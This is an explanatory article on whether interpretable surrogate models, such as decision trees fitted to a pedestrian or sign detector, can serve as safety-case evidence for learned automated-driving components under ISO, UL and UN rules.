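# Interpretable Surrogate Models as Safety Evidence for Learned Automated-Driving Components

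## Learned driving components, surrogate models and safety cases

An interpretable surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that engineers fit to the behaviour of a complex one so that people can learn something about the complex model by reading the simple one. In automated driving, the complex model is usually a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, predicts where other cars will go or chooses a path. Such a network learns millions of parameters from data, and nobody can check them line by line as they would conventional software. A developer who wants to put the vehicle on the road must still argue that it is safe enough, often in a document called a safety case. The question is whether a surrogate can serve as evidence in that argument.

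### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally built automated vehicles as a chain of separate stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. The first is sensing, in which cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. Perception then turns this data into a description of the scene. An object detector, for example, typically outputs a box around each object in the image and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates how those road users will move, planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control carries out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. A learned component is any part of this chain whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

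The division into stages makes mistakes easier to find, because a person can inspect each stage's output. But a detector that reports only a box and a label discards the rest of the scene, which a later stage might have needed. Errors can also affect later stages. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning.

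End-to-end networks are a response to these problems. In the narrowest sense, such a network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. ALVINN, a network from 1989, mapped a small camera image and a laser range image to a steering direction through a single hidden layer of 29 units. The term is now used more broadly. According to Guan and colleagues, many current systems still detect objects, draw maps and predict motion internally, but their builders train these parts together toward the final driving plan. Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and the British company Wayve trains one network for the entire task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design. The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned numerical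 codes that people cannot read, but the model also outputs human-readable objects and road features.

The outputs that a learned component exposes affect what a surrogate can approximate. A detector has a defined output, so engineers can build a surrogate that predicts, for example, whether the detector will place a box around a pedestrian under given conditions. If a network exposes only a final trajectory, the surrogate has to approximate whole driving decisions, which depend on far more factors.

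### A hazard with no fault

Suppose a car is driving west late on a clear winter afternoon. The low sun washes out the camera image, and the detector returns no bounding box for a woman on the crossing ahead. The prediction stage therefore does not forecast her movement, and the planner maintains the car's speed. The car is about to hit her, even though no hardware has failed and the software is running as written.

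In the terms of ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards of this kind, the detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

Such weaknesses are inherent in machine learning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) attributes them partly to gaps in the training data and human errors in labelling training images. Training also tends to favour common situations at the expense of rare ones, and sometimes leaves a system dependent on a coincidence in the data. For example, a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built this way will never be perfect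 and that designers have to plan for that.

Crashes resembling the example have happened. In 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) software killed a woman on an Arizona highway. She had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in sun glare, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation and by March 2026 had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. The software is a driver-assistance system, so a human remained responsible for watching the road. The investigation was still under way in July 2026.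 NHTSA is treating the missing warnings as a possible defect, which suggests that the line between a fault and an insufficiency is partly legal.

One remedy is to keep the car away from conditions it cannot handle. Developers define an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to drive. The National Academies give the example of a system designed only for freeways in daytime and good weather. But the car then needs to detect when it has left its ODD, and if that detection relies on a learned component, it will sometimes fail too.

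### What a surrogate is, and what it is not

The low-sun problem would be easier to manage if engineers could see the conditions in which the detector fails, and a surrogate model is one attempt to show them. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications on explanation methods, defines an interpretable surrogate model as an interpretable-by-design model that approximates the behaviour of a black-box algorithm and so provides intelligible explanations of it. The review calls a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the causal process that produced the output from the input.

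For the pedestrian detector, engineers might gather many images of pedestrians and record conditions such as the sun's height, the pedestrian's distance and the weather for each one. They run the detector on every image, note whether it found the pedestrian, and train a small decision tree to predict that result from the recorded conditions. One branch of the tree might predict a miss when the sun is ahead of the car and less than 10 degrees above the horizon, and the pedestrian is more than 30 metres away. The tree never receives the images and never drives the car. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the detector's actual results on a stated set of inputs.

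The network remains as unreadable as it was before. Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish an interpretable system from an explainable one, whose output merely comes with an explanation, and they caution that such an explanation may not reflect the causal chain that produced the output. A surrogate makes a network explainable in this sense. It is one of five categories of method in their review:

| Category | How it works | Main attraction | Main drawback |
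|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | A readable model makes the decision itself | May allow formal verification of safety claims | Needs extensive domain knowledge to build |
| Interpretable surrogate model | A readable model approximates a black box and explains it | Allows thorough analysis of perception errors | Cannot give formal guarantees on safety |
| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks the black box's output during operation | Works with existing systems | May overlook unsafe actions if it is too simple or wrong |
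| Auxiliary explanations | The black box yields extra information as it runs, such as a heat map | Costs little to produce | Usually reveals too little to improve safety |
| Interpretable safety validation | A readable algorithm steers the surrounding road users in tests, to provoke failures | Finds distinctive failure scenarios | Runs too slowly for use after deployment |

People easily confuse surrogates with hybrid designs, in which an interpretable model operates in the vehicle, beside the learned component or in its place. (Kapse uses "hybrid" for mixtures of modular and end-to-end architecture instead.) If a decision tree in the car decides when to brake, or blocks a dangerous plan from the network, the car follows the tree's rules. A surrogate stays in the laboratory, and its rules hold for the car only to the extent that the network behaves the same way. A checking layer makes a design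 hybrid in this sense only if the layer is interpretable. Waymo's cars, for example, carry a separate system that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that system as AI-based too, so it is not necessarily interpretable.

A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, also differs from a surrogate. It describes only one decision and contains no rule that could be applied to the next image, whereas a surrogate of the kind described above covers a range of inputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that heat maps can be fragile and unreliable.

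The word "surrogate" is ambiguous, because engineers also use it for any fast approximation of a slow model, whether or not people can interpret it. Waymo, for instance, distils large "teacher" models into smaller "student" models that reproduce the teachers' behaviour with less computation. According to Waymo, some students drive the car and others run large-scale simulations. Like interpretable surrogates, the students approximate a larger model, but they are built for speed and are no easier for an assessor to interpret.

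Published research uses the term "surrogate" more loosely than the definition does. Kuznietsov and colleagues list ten works as surrogate methods, but they classify six as scoring the importance of input features and only four as condensing the black box into a simpler model. One of the six uses a deep neural network to generate the explanations. Anyone who receives a "surrogate" as evidence should first find out what kind of method it is.

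### The safety case

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and logical reasoning behind every safety claim. An independent assessor, which can be a person or body inside or outside the developer, examines the safety case.

A small invented example, using the decision tree from above, shows the parts:

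- Claim: within its ODD, which excludes driving toward a low sun, the detector reliably finds pedestrians less than 50 metres away.
- Argument: the tree contains no branch other than low sun that leads to misses at this distance, and the tree behaves like the detector, so the detector has no other such weakness.
- Evidence: the tree itself, and a test on 20,000 images in which its predictions matched the detector's results 98 percent of the time.
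- Defeater: the 400 images on which the two disagree may include pedestrians whom the detector misses in some other condition, such as deep shade.

The claim is that the system has a certain property, and the evidence establishes facts relevant to that claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the argument as the bridging rule between them. The weak point in this argument is the word "so", where a property of the detector is inferred from a property of the tree. We can call this inference the "transfer step".

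A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Defeaters matter because safety arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the lower-level claims support the main one without making it certain (*CoDefeater*, 2024). *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, calls on developers to search for defeaters systematically and record them, to guard against confirmation bias. According to the manifesto, assurance cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written rationale for every defeater, which is most useful when a developer has dismissed the defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasons. In the example above, the developer would have to open the 400 images and report what they show.

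### Why testing leaves a gap

Developers need such arguments partly because they cannot test the detector enough. The National Academies explain that mathematical methods can certify a network against some narrow classes of disturbance but do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. But nobody can collect data for every possible combination of camera image and lidar scan.

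Driving on real roads has the same limit. By August 2026 Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo still considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road. A failure that occurs once in a billion miles would probably not have appeared in that record. The record also spans many versions of the software, because Waymo keeps retraining its models. Good results from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Simulation adds far more miles but assumes that the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter.

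Unlike a test campaign, which yields a count of failures, a surrogate describes when they occur. An engineer could compare that description with the ODD, check it for physical plausibility and extend it, with some risk, to untested situations. Regulators have a use for such descriptions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked which reduced-visibility conditions the company's system cannot recognise, and how far away the system can classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. But a description can be clear and plausible and still be wrong about the network, and Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it is hard to quantify how faithfully a surrogate represents its parent model.

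One position is that a surrogate with high enough fidelity can count as safety evidence for a learned driving component, so an assessor may treat what it shows as true of the network. Another is that it cannot, because the car runs the network, not the surrogate, and the rare inputs on which the two differ may be the ones that lead to injury. On that view, a developer who wants the benefits of a readable model should run that model in the vehicle. A third is that the answer depends on the claim being supported. The decision tree in the example might be good enough to justify testing at sunset but not to show that the network is safe at other times.

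## What the safety standards ask for

None of the main safety standards for automated vehicles requires a surrogate model. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards describe the outcomes a developer must achieve and leave the methods open. A developer may therefore offer a surrogate as evidence under any of them, but it helps only if it supports something the standard requires.

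The standards also differ in how firmly they require things. In ISO documents the word "shall" marks a requirement, while an annex labelled "informative" contains only guidance. All the standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers work out which malfunctions could hurt people and set safety goals for the vehicle. They then take measures against random hardware failures, such as a corrupted memory cell, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake. For the pedestrian detector, the standard covers a broken camera cable or a bug in the code that resizes images, but not the detector's weakness in low sun. According to ISO 21448, *Road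 vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is itself safe. A surrogate is of little use for ISO 26262 because it describes what a network has learned, not how hardware or code might break.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a component's poor performance in low sun. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and ISO considers it particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

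The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the pedestrian detector, the areas might look like this:

- Known and not hazardous: the detector finds pedestrians under an overcast sky, and tests have confirmed it.
- Known and hazardous: the detector misses pedestrians in front of a low sun, and the engineers are aware of this.
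- Unknown and hazardous: the detector also misses people under large umbrellas, but nobody has noticed.
- Unknown and not hazardous: the detector copes with a situation that nobody has thought of.

Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. Testing and analysis turn unknown hazards into known ones, which developers then address with a better detector or a narrower ODD. One clause of the standard therefore covers identifying potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

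A surrogate can help with some of this work. A branch of the decision tree might reveal a combination of conditions that no engineer had listed. But the tree can only split on conditions that someone chose to record. If umbrellas aren't labeled in the images, the tree can't identify them as a hazard.

ISO 21448 also requires acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after all improvements, such as a maximum number of dangerous events per million hours of driving. Separate clauses cover the residual risk from known and from unknown hazardous scenarios. A surrogate cannot estimate either risk by itself. Its branches describe the conditions in which a miss is likely, but engineers still need data on how often cars meet those conditions. The branches also provide no estimate of the risk from hazards that nobody has found. The standard's guidance on machine learning is in Annex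 D, which is informative and so does not require anyone to explain a network.

### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. The current text, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Each clause has a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the prompts come in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The lists are not exhaustive, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

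UL 4600 does not require any specific technology or design approach, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors. It serves as an umbrella for ISO 26262 and similar standards without requiring any one of them. UL 4600 therefore permits surrogates, but a developer who used one would have additional obligations. The standard's scope, as the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including test data and machine-learning training data. The 20,000 images in the earlier example are test data, so the developer would have to consider whether they include too many easy scenes. The scope also includes the effects of imprecise simulation models, which matters if some of the images come from a simulator.

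The independent assessor, who under UL 4600 may be an employee of the developer, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance.

Under that division of labour, an assessor who checks a surrogate-based argument for completeness would notice if the developer had supplied no fidelity test. Others judge the technical question of whether a 98 percent match justifies applying conclusions about the tree to the detector, and they may be close colleagues of the people who built the tree. Outsiders may be unable to check their answer, because the assessment report covers how far the developer has conformed to the standard but does not disclose the contents of the safety case.

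### ISO/PAS 8800 and arguments about AI

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is more provisional than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies.

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead concentrates on principles for the assurance argument that each developer writes for its own project. Priyadershi and colleagues note that Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems. That annex is informative, so ISO/PAS 8800 does not require explainability.

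A surrogate can help developers meet some of the specific requirements. Hawkins (2025) sets out many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. Developers must report when an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. One of the documents they produce is a record of "known insufficiencies of the AI system and the corresponding subdomains of the input space". A decision tree fitted to a detector's misses is close to a first draft of that record, because each branch that predicts misses marks out a region of the input space. Engineers can then run the detector on new images from such a region. If it fails on those too, the test results support the finding without relying on the tree.

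Verification must also provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", which is harder to provide this way. A tree with no alarming branches could support that confidence only through the transfer step.

For a complete automated driving system, developers can combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification whose Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 as complementary frameworks that fill gaps left by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 at higher levels of automation. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole driving system, so evidence about a single detector, including any surrogate, would most naturally go in the part of the argument that follows ISO/PAS 8800.

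### A stop-sign detector as a worked example

Hawkins, who specialises in safety cases at the University of York, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that detects road signs in camera images. The example runs from the first requirements to the final tests and shows the kind of evidence a developer might assemble.

The work begins with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how many video frames the car needs to confirm a sign, and how far away it must detect the sign to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

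- The component correctly detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the component reports none, with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- The component places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is there because another driver may run into a car that stops for no reason.

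Hawkins then converts these requirements into a target that suits machine learning, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1. A detector scores well if it finds the signs that are present, reports few that are not, and draws boxes that overlap closely with the correct ones. The developer has to justify the threshold by showing that it is strict enough to satisfy the three original requirements. The detector must also reach the target across a range of weather, lighting and sign conditions:

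| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

These levels allow 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. If every combination were viable for every class, there would be more than 74,000 cases to cover, more than the number of images. The developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Heavy rain is too scarce in the data, so they add synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

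Next, the developers train many candidate versions of YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They keep the candidates that meet the targets and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. They record the reasons for each choice in a development log.

People who took no part in the development then create a separate dataset for verification. They include extra images at the extremes of the table and some especially difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The testers measure robustness with a method called DeepCert, which finds how much disturbance the detector tolerates before it falls below its target. When artificial haze was used to simulate fog, the chosen model kept a mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim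 was to show that the detector spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but a haze level alone does not show that.

Hawkins bases the argument on justified requirements, documented data, the development log and tests of the detector itself, and mentions no surrogate model or explanation method among the evidence. A developer can evidently build a substantial case without a surrogate, although the example covers a single pass through the process and only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so a fuller argument might include one.

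A surrogate could still reveal patterns of failure that don't show up in the averages. Suppose the detector finds 19 of every 20 stop signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame. It would meet the 95 percent requirement, but a car approaching a missed sign would get no warning. If the missed signs had something in common, such as damage combined with glare, a tree fitted to the test results might reveal it. The haze test would not, because it varies only one condition.

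### Whether the evidence must show causes

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA interpret the standards as more demanding. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, leading to an AI error that spreads through the system. Safety analysis has to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in that chain. Many published explanation methods don't produce such a chain. The most common one, SHAP, scores each input feature by its contribution to the model's output. The result is a ranked list, which would not show how causes lead to effects even if the scores were improved.

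To find out how far this mismatch extends, they derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, which is guidance on assuring machine-learning components. They grouped the criteria into seven stages of a system's life and scored six types of explanation on whether their output could satisfy each criterion even in principle. Structural causal models, graphs with arrows from causes to effects, were the only type with no failures. Methods that represent causes outscored the others by at least half the available points in hazard identification, data management and incident investigation. In the other four stages, which include verification and monitoring on the road, other methods did as well or better.

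Interpretable surrogates are not among the six types, but a tree fitted to ordinary test results would face the same objection as SHAP, because it shows which conditions accompany misses rather than which cause them. If most of the low-sun images also show wet roads, the tree may split on the wrong condition. Engineers can reduce this problem by changing one condition at a time, for instance by adding glare to an image and rerunning the detector. A tree fitted to those results would come closer to showing causes.

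Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that their strict reading of the standards takes "causal" in Judea Pearl's sense, in which observing a condition differs from deliberately setting it. They accept that other readings would produce criteria that favour particular methods less.

Their own experiment also shows that evidence of the right form can still be wrong. They studied a network that plans a car's trajectory, using 1,996 real driving clips and seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, rain and excessive brightness. A direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven affected the trajectory. The fitted causal graph linked only three of them to the trajectory. It left out fog, rain, motion blur and sensor occlusion, possibly because their effects were weak. An engineer who relied on the graph to list triggering conditions would have missed those four.

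SHAP had a different problem, which makes its feature ranking weak evidence about the network whatever the standards mean by "cause". The researchers applied it to a surrogate of sorts, a model that predicted how far the network's trajectory would deviate. That model explained only about 12 percent of the variation on clips it had not seen.

### Transparency in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most direct discussion of explanations is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI in safety functions across all industries. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

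The report divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but developers can compensate with additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, no adequate methods exist yet. Deep-learning models tend to fall into Class II or III, and in one automotive example the report puts a camera-based perception network in Class II.

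In theory, engineers could treat a network as Class I if they could extract a complete account of its behaviour that people understood. According to the report, this is generally harder than the alternative, which is to look for indirect evidence in how the developers chose their data and trained and tested the network. Hawkins largely takes the second approach for the stop-sign detector.

Decision trees used in practice can quickly grow too complex to follow. As one remedy, the report recommends "born-again tree ensembles", a method that replaces a large collection of trees with a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. The single tree is a perfect surrogate, so the transfer step needs no statistical support. The method does not work on a neural network that processes camera images.

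The guidance on networks is more cautious. An evaluation should cover whether an explanation is correct, complete and reproducible as well as understandable. The report describes explanations drawn from the middle layers of a deep network as "not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", since unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate them. A surrogate avoids that problem because it does not draw on the network's layers, but it still depends on the transfer step.

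The Bureau of Indian Standards text nevertheless encourages developers to evaluate interpretability and document the results, even when a full explanation is not possible. Such an evaluation helps them compare models and investigate failures. The text also suggests using explanation methods to analyse a trained model's behaviour and to check whether a dataset is complete. But it gives little guidance on what counts as adequate evidence. Its automotive example lists interpretability among seven desirable properties but works through only one, the specification of the data.

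The report also suggests using "student" networks as monitors. Developers can train a student on the main network's outputs and run it in the vehicle to predict how far to trust each output.

A separate scale grades AI by how a system uses it. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, it is only a development tool. Level C covers AI with an indirect influence on a safety function, and level D covers AI with no influence. A decision tree used only in the laboratory belongs at level B. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses uses that correspond to levels A and C, and ISO states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. It has a general clause on confidence in development tools, but it contains much more about the detector than about the surrogate used to examine it. An interpretable model that operates in the vehicle would clearly be within its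 scope.

### Editions in use and in preparation

Several of these documents are under revision, so a safety case should state which edition it follows.

| Document | Edition in use | Work under way |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Third edition in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Second edition at working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | No later edition listed by June 2026 |
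| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Proposals for a version in several parts |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, 2025 | None listed |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First edition, 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 22440 in draft as its successor |

The draft of ISO 21448 is at an early stage, and ISO has so far kept the scope of the 2022 edition. The plans for ISO/PAS 8800 go further. In February 2026, ISO listed proposals for one part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements (ISO, 2026). According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, the general requirements would apply to any AI technology, and later parts would add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Requirements for explanations could therefore end up in a part that does not yet exist.

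ISO/IEC TS 22440 may affect surrogates sooner. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Part 1 will set requirements where TR 5469 offers only guidance. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1's scope includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. The scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development. A developer who offers a surrogate as safety evidence is using it for verification, so the new requirements could apply to the surrogate itself.

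## What regulators require and what they have approved

In Europe, a manufacturer needs government approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle, and the approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument as well as the vehicle. US federal law requires no advance approval, although NHTSA can investigate a vehicle and order a recall afterwards. Neither system requires a surrogate model, but one could help a manufacturer meet some of the European requirements. A surrogate that forms part of a simulation has to meet requirements of its own.

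### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start writing such a regulation into its national rules but can give notice that it is unable to.

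Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the end of 2026. A United Nations notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, one of the manufacturer's main duties is to run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. The management system consists of company procedures, such as those for tracking test failures or deciding whether a retrained detector is ready for release. The European Commission's earlier *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has similar elements. Under that regulation, a manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it discovers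 major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately.

The manufacturer must also present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules relied on the safety case and set no single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, reports a similar point made in March 2026 by Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group: the regulations depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests. This gives a surrogate more scope than a fixed test would, such as whether a car stops for a dummy on a test track, because a safety case can draw on any evidence that the assessor finds convincing.

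Manufacturers support the safety case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Experts are writing an interpretation document that will explain, among other things, how much testing is enough. It will add no obligations, and the World Forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers evaluate test coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and compliance with road rules. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that none of these measures is robust alone.

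Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. Under another Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case. For example, if the safety case makes the earlier claim that the detector's only weakness at short range is low sun, an assessor could test the car in deep shade. The tests may be run in simulation and may go beyond the ODD.

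After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report problems. In the EU, for example, it must report injuries and serious damage without delay, and some other problems within a month. Each year it must also show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the authority's pre-launch assessment. Such reports could expose a misleading surrogate. If a surrogate decision tree predicted reliable detection in rain and the fleet then missed pedestrians in rain, the developer would have to correct both the safety case and the tree.

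The European Commission has tested simple indicators for this kind of monitoring on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators are easy to understand, but they show only that a situation is dangerous, not which part of the driving system let it develop.

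### What the UN rules say about AI

Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, describes the new rules as technology-neutral and performance-based. A neural network must therefore meet the same requirements as hand-written software. The draft global regulation contained a statement on artificial intelligence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal by OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents suppliers, to clarify that statement. But the topics GlobalAutoRegs lists for the November 2026 version of the interpretation document do not include explainability.

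The proposed guidance comes closest to requiring an explanation in its treatment of crashes. SAE International, an engineering association, proposed that a manufacturer carry out a root cause analysis of any collision during approval testing. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes.

That is harder for an end-to-end system than for a modular one, a problem Japan raised in October 2026. Its paper lists limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the root causes of accidents. Japan proposed that the working group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amend the rules.

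A surrogate could suggest a root cause, for instance by showing that similar misses cluster in one kind of glare. Engineers would still have to confirm that cause on the network itself.

The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would regulate manufacturers more than their models, with auditors examining how a manufacturer handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. The system is meant to avoid separate AI test procedures for each product and a new approval for each model update.

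This seems to conflict with the World Forum's existing guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the Forum's recommendation that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The disagreement matters for surrogates because a tree fitted to one version of a detector may not accurately describe the next. If authorities do not examine each update, only the manufacturer's own procedures can ensure that the tree is retested.

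The new regulations also have gaps that affect every kind of evidence. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Until the drafters fix this, two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence on the same point.

### When a surrogate counts as a simulation tool

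The UN regulations require virtual test tools, such as simulators, to meet credibility criteria. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that a human driver must supervise, has an annex on the credibility of these tools. The EU regulation of 2022 sets out detailed credibility criteria for "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" used to validate an automated driving system.

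Whether that includes a surrogate depends on the definitions. The regulation defines a model as a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, and a simulation model as a model whose input variables vary over time.

Suppose engineers want to test a planner in a million simulated street crossings. Producing realistic camera images for all of them would take too long, so they leave out the images and the detector. Instead, the decision tree predicts at each moment whether the detector would have found the pedestrian, using inputs that change as the car moves, such as distance and the angle of the sun. The tree is therefore a simulation model, and the credibility rules apply to it.

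Other uses are less clear. The regulation tells assessors to consider how badly people could be hurt and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full credibility assessment, some need none, and for others the assessor decides. Applied to the decision tree, the rules would probably work like this:

| Use of the tree | Do the credibility rules apply? | Reason |
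|---|---|---|
| It replaces the detector in simulated drives that support approval | Yes | The results depend directly on the tree |
| It selects scenarios for a full simulator to run | The assessor would probably decide | The tree produces no test results but could leave out dangerous scenarios |
| It summarises the detector's results on recorded images | Probably not | Nobody is running a simulation |

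A manufacturer could still include a tree from the last row in its safety case. The authority could then inspect the tree as part of the manufacturer's analysis, but the detailed criteria for simulation models would not apply.

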